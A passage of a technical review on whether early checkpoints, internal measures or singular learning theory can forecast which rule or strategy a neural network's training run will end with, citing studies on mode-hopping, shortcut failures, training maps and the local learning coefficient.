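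The training objective and network size also matter. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, and only predicting every word in the sequence gave consistently high diagnostic accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained question-forming networks with 80 seeds on data in which 90% of the relevant sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy and seldom committed to either rule. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. These runs lasted 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues', so longer training does not necessarily bring every seed to the same rule.

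### Mode-hopping in language-model pretraining

Large language models also switch between strategies. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 7 to 70 billion weights from the OLMo 3 and Apertus families, which have published training data and intermediate checkpoints. They use "mode-hopping" to mean frequent, sudden switches between following a shallow pattern and working out the answer.

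Wen and colleagues measured this with prompts in which a shallow pattern gives the wrong answer. One prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by "68 − 60". A model that continues the pattern gives the next number in the list, while one that does the arithmetic gives 8. Other prompts reverse the labels on film reviews or contain questions with a tempting wrong answer. For most of the tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a switch.

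On the sums, the 32-billion-weight OLMo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets were stable throughout pretraining. The model's probabilities also swung, so counting answers as right or wrong does not fully explain the changes in score.

Each model had only one pretraining run, and the study's four seeds changed the examples in the prompts. The results therefore show switching within a run, but not how much runs with different training seeds differ.

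The same checkpoint can follow the general rule on one task and a shallow pattern on another. Across OLMo checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of 0.43, and the correlation between review tasks and topic tasks was near zero. When Wen and colleagues reworded the examples in one dataset, performance on the original and reworded versions rose and fell together. A forecast therefore has to be about a particular pair of competing strategies.

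### Averaging checkpoints does not remove the hops

If a run were only jittering around one fixed solution, the average of several checkpoints' weights should be close to it. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints of the larger OLMo model, which made the swings on the number-pattern tests smaller but did not eliminate them.

Training single checkpoints for one more step hardly changed their answers, even with a very high learning rate. The switches between strategies must therefore build up over many steps, and an average of five checkpoints probably combines networks that really favour different strategies. Averaging more checkpoints might smooth the curve further, but it would hide the switching that a forecaster needs to know about.

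Wen and colleagues suggest limited capacity is the cause. A model has to fit a vast number of skills into a fixed number of weights, so the circuits (groups of units that carry out a computation) for general rules compete with those for shallow patterns learned earlier. The text in each stretch of training may then determine which circuits win.

Some evidence supports this. Larger models followed general rules more often, although they still switched between strategies on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues also continued training from one checkpoint on three different selections of text. The model kept switching when trained on randomly selected text. It settled on the shallow pattern when trained on text from stretches where the original run had moved toward that pattern, and on the general rule when the text came from stretches where the run had moved toward the rule.

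This experiment is better evidence for the role of the data than for that of capacity, since Wen and colleagues did not measure competing circuits directly and the larger models had no advantage at equal training compute. Because the original text was randomly shuffled, one stretch differed from the next only by chance. If the text does determine which strategy the model follows, the two strategies must be so closely balanced that chance differences are enough to change the outcome.

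### When to forecast "unstable"

A single early checkpoint is informative if the run has already committed to a rule and is unlikely to switch again. The checkpoint can't show whether this is true, because a run that scores 0% on the question task could keep the linear rule or be about to switch. If the data nearly always lead to one rule, the forecast will usually be right, but it could have been made from the data without the checkpoint.

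A single checkpoint can be more useful for predicting the results of further training from it. Wen and colleagues used their tests to choose a good OLMo checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a bad one at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general training with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that begin the model's reply with harmful text, compared with 21% for the later one. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose two extremes, so these results do not show how well the tests would rank ordinary checkpoints.

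If the strategy might still change, a forecaster needs a window of checkpoints. The average score in the window shows which rule has been ahead, and the total variation shows how much the run has switched. The checkpoints also need to be close together. Testing the OLMo model only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have shown a steady 81% and missed the collapse in between. Even steady scores can mislead if the window comes too early, as they would have when all of Qin and colleagues' question runs were at 0%.

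"Unstable" is the right forecast when the score keeps moving between extremes and the data contain competing evidence. If a run follows the hierarchical rule at 60% of its checkpoints and switches unpredictably, a forecast of "hierarchical" for the last checkpoint will be right only about 60% of the time. If the forecast is "unstable", the developer knows to change the data, or to test several checkpoints and choose one instead of keeping the last by default. Runs that have memorized their data need a separate label, because they are stable without following either rule.

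Qin and colleagues calculated total variation over whole runs and compared it with the final score. They did not test whether instability early in a run predicts instability later, which a forecaster would need to know.

Neither they nor Wen and colleagues measured loss barriers between checkpoints from before and after a switch. Juneja and colleagues saw some runs near the boundary between clusters drift toward the other side, so a run might change basins when it switches rules. But if a run can switch rules without leaving its basin, knowing the basin would not be enough to predict the rule.

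## Can measurements taken during a single run forecast its outcome?

A developer training only one network can't measure loss barriers between runs, but can record the network's loss, confidence and weight changes with almost no extra computation. A predictor based on these records must first be trained on earlier runs, but then needs data only from the run in progress. Monin's experiment with digit images is the most complete test of this idea so far.

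### Forecasting a shortcut failure

In Monin's experiment, a coloured pixel in each training image indicated whether the digit was low or high. The main network was tiny, with two convolutional layers of three channels each and a hidden layer of four units. Runs lasted up to 12,000 steps. A failure began when accuracy on clean images and on images with the pixel first differed by more than five percentage points, if the gap was also that wide at 81 or more of the next 90 steps.

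The predictor receives nine quantities at each step, all from training images:

- the loss and accuracy on the current batch of images
- the size of the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of the loss surface at the current weights
- the overall size of the weights, and how far they have moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence in its chosen answers, the same average over correct answers only, and the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability evenly over the answers.

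Monin summarized each quantity over the latest 100 steps by its current value, mean, standard deviation and slope. This gives 36 numbers, which a logistic regression combines into one probability:

p(t) = σ(w · x(t) + b).

Here x(t) is the list of 36 numbers at step t, w is the list of their learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the estimated probability that a failure will begin within the next 200 steps, and a value above 0.5 counts as a warning.

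Half of the test cases came from the last 200 steps before a failure and half from earlier in the same runs. The predictor's training and test cases came from different runs. The table shows the share of cases the predictor classified correctly in held-out runs and in two batches of new runs.

| Information used | Held-out runs | New batch 1 | New batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, all four summaries | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
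| All nine quantities, mean only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All nine quantities, current value only | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Everything except loss and accuracy | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Monin's time-only baseline did no better than guessing, so the failures do not just occur at a typical step. But runs learn at different speeds, so the full predictor may partly be measuring how much a network has learned. Removing loss and accuracy from its inputs lowered the score only slightly, but Monin points out that confidence and entropy can carry much of the same information. The weights and gradients still predicted failures without any direct measure of the network's answers, which is better evidence of a signal separate from learning progress.

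### False alarms and excluded runs

A run's recent history is most useful for avoiding false alarms. In runs that never failed, a predictor using only current values gave warnings at 75% to 82% of steps. Using the means instead reduced this to between 9% and 13%, and using all four summaries to about 3%.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate means about 350 steps with a false warning in a 12,000-step run. These probably come in clusters, because neighbouring 100-step windows overlap almost completely, but a developer who stopped each run at its first warning might still lose many good runs. The false-alarm rates for the two new batches come from only 6 and 10 runs that never failed.

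Monin included a failing run only if it had at least 500 steps before the failure, which excluded the fastest failures. More than half of the remaining failures still came within about the first 900 steps, so even a warning just 200 steps ahead could save most of the compute for a 12,000-step run.

Even a correct warning doesn't show which strategy the run will end with, because the gap has to last only about 90 steps and the run could in principle recover later. Monin also didn't compare the predictor with the obvious alternative of testing on clean images and extrapolating the gap. The main advantage of using training statistics is that it doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is, as this alternative would.

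### Transfer to another network design

If a predictor worked only for the network design it was trained on, a developer would need many finished runs of each new design. Monin applied the same predictor, without retraining, to 49 runs of a network with two fully connected hidden layers of four and two units.

Accuracy with all nine quantities fell from 0.74 to 0.58. With confidence and entropy alone it was 0.65, compared with 0.66 on the original design. With weights and gradients alone it was 0.38, worse than guessing. The size of a gradient depends on how many weights a network has and how they are arranged, whereas a confidence of 90% means the same thing in any classifier.

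All 49 of these runs failed, so they can't show how often the predictor would give false alarms on the new design. The shortcut was also as simple as possible, a single pixel that always indicated the correct label. Monin does not claim that the same quantities would predict the outcome for larger models or other changes in the data.

### Signals before a delayed improvement

Forecasting when grokking will occur is a similar problem, except that the coming change is an improvement. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, describes networks that keep reorganizing internally after they appear to have finished learning by the usual metrics. Measuring this reorganization could give advance notice of grokking.

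Curvature measured during a run may forecast its outcome. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, in which networks calculate remainders. The weights moved mainly along one direction during training. Curvature in the perpendicular directions grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalized. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

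A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalize. The lead time of 600 to 1,600 steps comes from networks that did generalize, so it can be used to estimate when a network will generalize, assuming it eventually does. Forecasting whether it will generalize also requires knowing how often curvature rises in networks that never do.

### Training maps

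In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for distinct phases in a run's statistics rather than a single warning sign. They recorded 14 measures of the weights, such as their average size and spread, at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. The model assumes that every checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values of the measures, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. A training map is a diagram of these states and the moves between them.

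They made maps for several tasks, with 40 seeds each. When networks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, some runs converged thousands of epochs before others. All the runs began in the same state but left it by different routes. As they left that state, the overall size of the weights fell moderately in the fastest runs and fell less or more in slower ones.

Whether the map forked depended on the training setup as well as the task. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed one path. After Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilize training, the map forked at the start. Runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch after about 7,300. In the remainder task, adding a stabilizing component and reducing the batch size eliminated the forks, and the networks converged about 30 times faster.

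To relate the maps to convergence time, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of its checkpoints that each run spent in each state:

P(k) = (number of checkpoints in state k) / (total number of checkpoints).

A linear regression on these shares explained 98% of the variance in convergence time for the remainder task and 91% for the destabilized image classifier. It explained only 9% for the standard image classifier, and that fit was not statistically significant.

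The shares come from complete runs, so these are not forecasts, as Hu and colleagues make clear. Part of the fit also follows from how the shares are defined, because a run that converges late has less time left to spend in the states after convergence. The early forks suggest that a real forecast might be possible, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one. They instead recommend training a few seeds briefly to see whether they already vary. A developer could then learn whether a setup is sensitive to the seed before any run has finished.

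### Training maps for language models

Van der Wal and colleagues used training maps to see when the two failed PolyPythias runs, both at the largest model size, went wrong. The maps for all the other runs, at every model size, were straight lines through the states. The two failed runs entered one of the states too early, never made the usual next transition, and later returned to an earlier state. They deviated from the usual sequence long before their benchmark scores fell.

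Van der Wal and colleagues then used the number of checkpoints in each state to predict the final benchmark score. For the largest models, the regression explained 99% of the variance, mainly because the two failed runs were so far from the other eight. It was also fitted to only ten runs. The counts for the five states always add up to the same total, so the regression had four independent inputs, and four inputs of pure noise would explain about 44% of the variance among ten runs on average. At the four smaller sizes, the regression explained between 3% and 75% of the variance.

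States learned from smaller models were almost as useful. When van der Wal and colleagues labelled the checkpoints of the largest models with states fitted to models of 31, 70 or 160 million weights, the regression still explained at least 96% of the variance. This could reduce the computation needed to make a map, although the regression used the large models' final scores.

The method did not work as an early forecast, because a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run. Stopping a bad run that late would save little. A developer would have had reason to suspect the two failed runs anyway, because their training loss spiked.

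### A useful measure can stop working later in training

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, found that an internal measure can track out-of-distribution accuracy early in training but stop tracking it later. In the experiment, one network describes a subject, a verb and an object in up to six letters, and another has to reconstruct the meaning from those letters. The networks invent the code themselves. In a perfectly regular code, the same letter in the same position would always stand for the same word.

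Across 20 seeds, pairs with more regular codes did better on unfamiliar combinations at epoch 100 of 800, but this relation had disappeared by epoch 500. Conklin's explanation is that by then every code was regular enough for the task, so further regularity made no difference. Regularity and accuracy were measured in the same period of training, so this isn't a forecast of the final result. It does show that a measure can be useful early in training even if it doesn't distinguish finished runs, and a predictor may need different measures at different stages.

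At least one internal measure still correlates with the outcome at the end of training. Conklin also trained ten transformers to turn questions into database queries. At the final step, the networks that kept different word pairs more separate in their activations tended to do better on the out-of-distribution test, with a correlation of 0.65. Ten runs are few for a study that tried several measures, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the invented codes.

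Conklin comes closest to a forecast with the 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues pretrained with different seeds. Conklin measured the share of each copy's activation space that encoded information about neighbouring words, which had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy after fine-tuning on QNLI, a question-and-answer task. For sentiment classification, the share encoding individual words correlated more strongly with accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.25.

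The analysis counted five fine-tuned versions of each copy separately, although there were only 25 independent pretraining runs. With 25 data points, a correlation of 0.25 would not be statistically significant. The tests were also ordinary benchmarks, so they show which pretrained networks will perform slightly better on a task but not which rule they will use. The linear probe that Yang and Park fitted to their city networks has a similar limitation.

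### Geometry and circuits in finished networks

Other researchers have looked for measures that predict out-of-distribution performance in networks that have already finished training. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied the activations in the layer just before an image classifier's output. The activations for all pictures of one class form a cloud of points. If the clouds are easy to separate, they remain separable even after a random projection into a space with few dimensions. The number of dimensions needed for an even chance of separating them is

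N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and Ψ, the utility, is higher when the arrangement of the clouds makes them easier to separate.

A lower effective dimension D makes the training classes easier to separate, but it can also mean the network has discarded features it would need for other images. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, weight penalties and seeds. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on the 100 classes of a related dataset. Within each of five network designs, D on the original classes correlated with accuracy on the new ones at 0.68 to 0.95. For accuracy on the original classes, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.76.

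Chou and colleagues also tested the method on pretrained classifiers from a public library, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The geometric measures, dimension and utility, correctly predicted which set would do better on another dataset 73% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary accuracy. The newer weights always had higher ordinary accuracy, so predictions based on it always favored them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right about 63% of the time, so the advantage of the geometric measures is smaller than the comparison suggests.

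In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared circuits instead of sets of activations. For each class of image, they extracted the circuit responsible for recognizing it in each of several visual styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A network scores well if it recognizes each class in a similar way across styles and uses different circuits for different classes.

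Across 48 finished networks, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlation for centered kernel alignment, which compares activations, was 0.58. There was one network for each combination of four designs, four training objectives and three kinds of regularization. The networks differed in much more than their seeds, and a score that separates different designs may not separate two runs of the same design.

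A developer could calculate either measure on an early checkpoint. But Chou et al. and Banerjee et al. tested finished networks, and a measure that distinguishes finished networks could mean something different halfway through training, as the regularity of Conklin's codes did.

### Following a shortcut inside the network

Two runs with the same out-of-distribution accuracy can make mistakes for different reasons, so forecasting a strategy requires a measure tied to a particular rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, tracked such measures in small transformers that classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. A shortcut for this task is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. Their diagnostic set contains only examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a network that follows it scores 0% and one that follows the true rule scores 100%.

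When the shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples, 23 of 30 networks with two layers and two attention heads per layer reached 100% on the diagnostic set at some point. None of the 30 networks with one layer and one head did. When the shortcut was right for only half of the examples, which made it useless, none of the 30 larger networks reached 100%.

Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong shortcut can help a network stop relying on it, if the network has enough capacity. The network soon has almost no loss on the examples that fit the shortcut, so the exceptions produce most of the gradient. In the larger networks, the gradient from the exceptions was on average 17 times as large as that from the other examples by the end of training. This evidence is correlational, because Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test the explanation.

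The sign of the shortcut inside a network is an attention head that focuses more on larger numbers. The rank correlation between a number's size and the head's preference for it is near 1 when the head picks out the largest number. This correlation peaked at 0.99 in the one-layer networks, which stayed trapped in the shortcut, and at 0.98 in the two-layer networks, most of which escaped, so the peak did not predict which networks would escape. By the end of training, the correlation was still 0.97 in the one-layer networks but had fallen to 0.68 in the two-layer ones.

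That comparison is between two designs. Among the 30 two-layer runs, which differed only in seed, the final attention on the largest number averaged 0.22 in runs that reached 100% and 0.62 in the others. The difference is clear, but it was measured at the end of training, when testing on the diagnostic set could already show a run's outcome.

Another possible early sign is a head that helps both on examples that fit the shortcut and on examples that break it. Such a head appeared in all 30 of the two-layer, two-head runs, after 960 epochs on average, yet seven of these runs never reached 100%. In networks with two layers and one head per layer, it appeared in 27 runs, and only 16 runs reached 100%. Its presence therefore does little to predict which runs will reach 100%. How early it appears might be a better predictor, but Chou and Hoang did not test this.

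The persistence baseline would also do badly here. Runs that eventually escaped the shortcut scored close to 0% on the diagnostic set at first, and began to improve anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into a 15,000-epoch run. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached 100%, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut. Chou and Hoang count a run as successful if it ever reaches 100%, so even a perfect forecast of success by their definition could be wrong about the final strategy.

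### Performance, timing and strategy

Sorting the results by what they predict separates the real forecasts from measurements of complete or finished runs.

| What the measurement concerns | Source | Point of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of a failure | Monin | Up to 200 steps before it | 71% to 74% of balanced cases correct |
| Timing of grokking | *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | 600 to 1,600 steps before it | Curvature rises first |
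| Timing of convergence | Hu and colleagues | Complete run | Up to 98% of variance explained |
| Final benchmark performance | van der Wal and colleagues | At least 84% of the run | Two failed runs stand out |
| Performance after fine-tuning | Conklin | End of pretraining | Correlation of 0.41 on one task |
| Performance on new image classes | Chou and colleagues | Finished network | 73% of choices between two sets of weights correct |
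| Performance on new image styles | Banerjee and colleagues | Finished network | Rank correlation of 0.88 |
| Strategy | Chou and Hoang | Checkpoints throughout the run | Internal signs of the shortcut, but no forecast |

Only Monin tested a predictor that gives warnings during a run and counted its false alarms. None of these experiments tested whether an early checkpoint can predict which rule a run will finally follow when the runs differ only in their seed.

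Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks would suit such a test because the same setup produces both outcomes and the diagnostic set distinguishes them clearly. A predictor could use the attention measurements from the first 1,000 epochs to forecast each run's score at epoch 15,000. Always predicting that a run will reach 100% at some point would be right for 77% of the seeds. A baseline for the final strategy would also have to account for the runs that later fall back.

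## Does the complexity of a solution tell which one training will reach?

The complexity of two competing solutions can suggest which one a training setup favours, but not which one a particular run will reach. This idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. In this theory, a solution is complex if its weights need precise values to keep the loss low.

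### Measuring complexity by volume

Suppose training has reached a solution w\*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (The full formula can also include a power of log(1/ε).) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so the volume shrinks faster around a complex solution than around a simple one.

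For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, it depends only on the sum of the two weights. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

In a conventional statistical model with d parameters and one best setting, λ is d/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, therefore equates simplicity with a smaller λ rather than fewer parameters.

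### Trading loss against complexity

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for each setting of the weights and updates it using n training examples. A setting's updated probability, called its posterior probability, is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples.

The posterior probability of the region around a solution depends on both its loss and its volume. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the solution's contribute little, so the region's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × V(1/n), or e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

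F ≈ nL + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a λ 20 higher. With n examples, its advantage from the lower loss is 0.001n, and its penalty for complexity is 20 log n. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is 184, so the simple solution is more probable. The complex solution becomes more probable at about 248,000 examples. With a million, its advantage is 1,000 and its penalty is 276.

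If two rules fit the training data equally well, as the linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions do, the nL terms cancel and only the λ terms differ. The rule with the lower λ is then about n^Δλ times as probable, where Δλ is the difference between the two values of λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, it is about 10,000 times as probable. If training runs were random draws from the posterior, nearly all would end with the same rule unless the two values of λ were almost equal.

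Watanabe also showed that the expected excess error of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n. This result applies only to data from the same source as the training data, so the simpler rule isn't necessarily the one a developer wants.

### A general solution that transformers abandon

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used this trade-off to explain why some networks learn a general method and later replace it with a memorized one.

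In their task, each sequence has a hidden vector t of eight numbers. The sequence contains 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y, where y is t · x plus some noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it, without changing its weights.

One way to estimate the hidden vector t is ridge regression, a standard method that works for any hidden vector. The other is to memorize the M training vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples so far. Memorizing has a lower loss than ridge regression on the training vectors but a higher loss on new ones.

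Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with different values of M for 150,000 steps each.

| Vectors used in training (M) | What the networks did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Memorized, with at most a partial move toward ridge regression |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then memorized |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

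With 128 vectors, the loss on new vectors was lowest at step 14,700, about a tenth of the way through training. A persistence forecast made at that point would have wrongly predicted the general method.

Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that a larger M reduces the loss advantage of memorizing and raises the λ of the memorizing solution. For intermediate M, training should therefore reach the simpler ridge solution first and the more accurate memorizing solution later. Their measurements mostly agreed with this explanation. As M grew, the loss gap shrank and the estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of ridge regression at about the values of M where networks began to approach ridge regression first. Unexpectedly, the estimate stopped rising once M exceeded 32 vectors.

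This account treats more training steps as if they were more data, which is only an analogy. Taken literally, it predicts that every network will eventually memorize, because memorizing always has a slightly lower loss. Yet the networks with 362 or more vectors never switched from ridge regression to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons, but don't reach a firm conclusion. All their networks had the same initial weights and seed, so the experiment shows how the data affects the outcome but doesn't test the effect of the seed.

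### Grokking as a move to a simpler solution

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to the opposite change, grokking, in which a model moves from memorizing to generalizing after a delay. The memorized and general solutions both have almost no training loss, so the theory favours whichever has the lower λ. Cullen and colleagues call the regions around these solutions basins, but they did not test for linear connectivity.

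Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime, p. Each network has one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs, which makes it simple enough for exact formulas. If the network memorizes while its hidden weights stay fixed, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a typical solution after the hidden weights have adapted to the task,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The formulas don't establish that the general solution is simpler. For the main experiment, which used p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorizing and about 80,900 for the general solution reached later, so the general solution appears more complex. Cullen and colleagues point out that its λ is lower if it effectively uses fewer hidden units. But it would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 for its λ to fall below even the highest value for memorizing. The formulas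 are also hard to compare because the one for memorizing ignores the hidden weights.

Measurements provide better evidence. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ throughout training for 100 seeds, using only training data. On average, λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the networks moved from a complex solution to a simpler one. However, Cullen and colleagues did not test whether an individual run's λ could predict when that run would generalize.

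The trade-off between loss and complexity doesn't explain the delay either. If two solutions have equal loss, the simpler one has the lower free energy whatever the amount of data, so something else must cause networks to memorize first. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimization process. Higher learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak in λ, which fits their account but doesn't follow from the theory.

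### Changing the data to change λ

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which rule networks learn by using the training data to change λ. Their small transformers judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. A network can learn the Nested rule, which requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, or the Equal-Count rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The string "))((" satisfies Equal-Count but not Nested.

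The training data contain no strings that Nested and Equal-Count classify differently, so both rules classify every training example correctly. The excluded strings form the diagnostic set, on which a network that follows Nested scores 100% and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

For each training example x, Wang and Murfet estimated how much giving it more weight would raise λ in a network that follows each rule. If these effects are χ_N(x) for Nested and χ_E(x) for Equal-Count, the simplest way to favour Nested is to change each example's weight in proportion to

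χ_E(x) − χ_N(x).

This puts more weight on examples that add more complexity to Equal-Count than to Nested.

Two kinds of example had especially different effects on the two rules. "Almost nested" strings are correctly formed except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one type, and the running count has more closing than opening parentheses for most of the string. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding more of them leaves the data consistent with both rules. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten shuffles of the data.

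| Training data | Change in estimated λ | Mean accuracy on the diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, but more for Nested | 49.7% |

Both times, the results shifted toward the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This is the most direct evidence that λ is related to the choice between rules. But Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, and it fell instead. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may be unreliable for larger ones.

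On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested. Every run used the same data and network design, so each rule's λ was the same in every run and can't explain why two seeds led to different rules. If every network had followed one of the two rules perfectly, a mean of 31% would imply a 69 to 31 split between the rules. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy, the posterior would give that split only if the two λ values differed by less than 0.1.

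Changing the data also changed how predictable the runs were. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, so forecasting the outcome required no checkpoint. With more "almost equal" strings, the mean was close to 50%. If each of those networks followed one rule, a forecast based only on the data would be little better than chance.

### Gradient descent does not sample the posterior

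*Math for AI safety* notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to the noisy gradient descent used to train neural networks. A training run follows a single path from its starting weights and may end in a region with little posterior probability. Wang and Murfet describe the link between the posterior and ordinary training as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

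Two recent papers on Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, narrow this gap. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), at small learning rates the noise pulls a network toward parts of the minimum-loss region where it can move in more directions without raising the loss. In image classifiers, Di Carlo and colleagues observed a similar force toward wider parts of a valley.

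*An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) gives the average time a network takes to leave a low-loss region by crossing a pass in the loss surface. This time depends on λ even if the height of the pass stays the same. A run may therefore remain in one solution long after another has become more probable under the posterior. However, the average doesn't show which runs will leave early.

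Comparing the λ values of two rules gives the same forecast for every seed, as Brown and Young's method did for their maze agents. To forecast individual runs, researchers could estimate λ at an early checkpoint in each and check whether it predicts the final rule. Carroll, Cullen, Wang and their co-authors did not try this.

### Estimates depend on the sampler

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use a sampler, a program that starts at the trained weights w\* and takes many small, noisy steps while being pulled back toward w\*. The estimate is

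λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*),

where nβ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. Around a simple solution, the sampler can move in more directions without raising the loss, so the estimate is lower.

Cullen and colleagues applied samplers with different settings to the same trained network. The estimate varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only the pull toward w\* and the step size. They conclude that estimates are comparable only if the settings are the same, and that exact comparisons with their formulas are difficult.

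Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for all their networks, but the sampler still had not fully settled for some of those that memorized a few vectors. Most of the sampling runs also failed a standard convergence test. The researchers judged this test too sensitive to trends that made little practical difference, and relied on other checks.

### Does λ add anything beyond curvature?

If the loss either rises like a parabola or stays flat in each direction around a solution, λ is half the number of curved directions, so one could calculate it from curvature alone. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether estimates of λ contain information beyond curvature in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They studied 144 components at 154 checkpoints while the model predicted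 closing brackets.

With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The estimates therefore described a wide area around the model, including networks that behaved differently. When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, the estimate came almost entirely from curvature. At one setting, the rest of the estimate was typically 0.032% of the curvature part.

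Samplers that left this area measured something beyond curvature, but it followed a trend shared across the model and did not indicate what a particular component was doing.

This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' finding that λ kept falling after grokking while total curvature began to rise. Total curvature adds up the steepness of every direction, whereas λ roughly counts the steep directions, so a network can become steeper in some directions, raising the total, while λ falls. An estimate of λ could therefore be more informative than a single measure of steepness, such as the sharpness that predicted poorly in the BERT runs, even if it adds nothing to a full description of the curvature.

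The estimates of λ were only loosely related to the components' effects on the model's predictions. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked the components by estimated λ and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

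## Has an agent's or language model's goal been forecast this way?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the basin a run occupies predicts an agent's goal or a language model's behaviour. Researchers have instead predicted behaviour from the training procedure or tested checkpoints for unwanted behaviour as it emerged.

### The seed can change what an agent pursues

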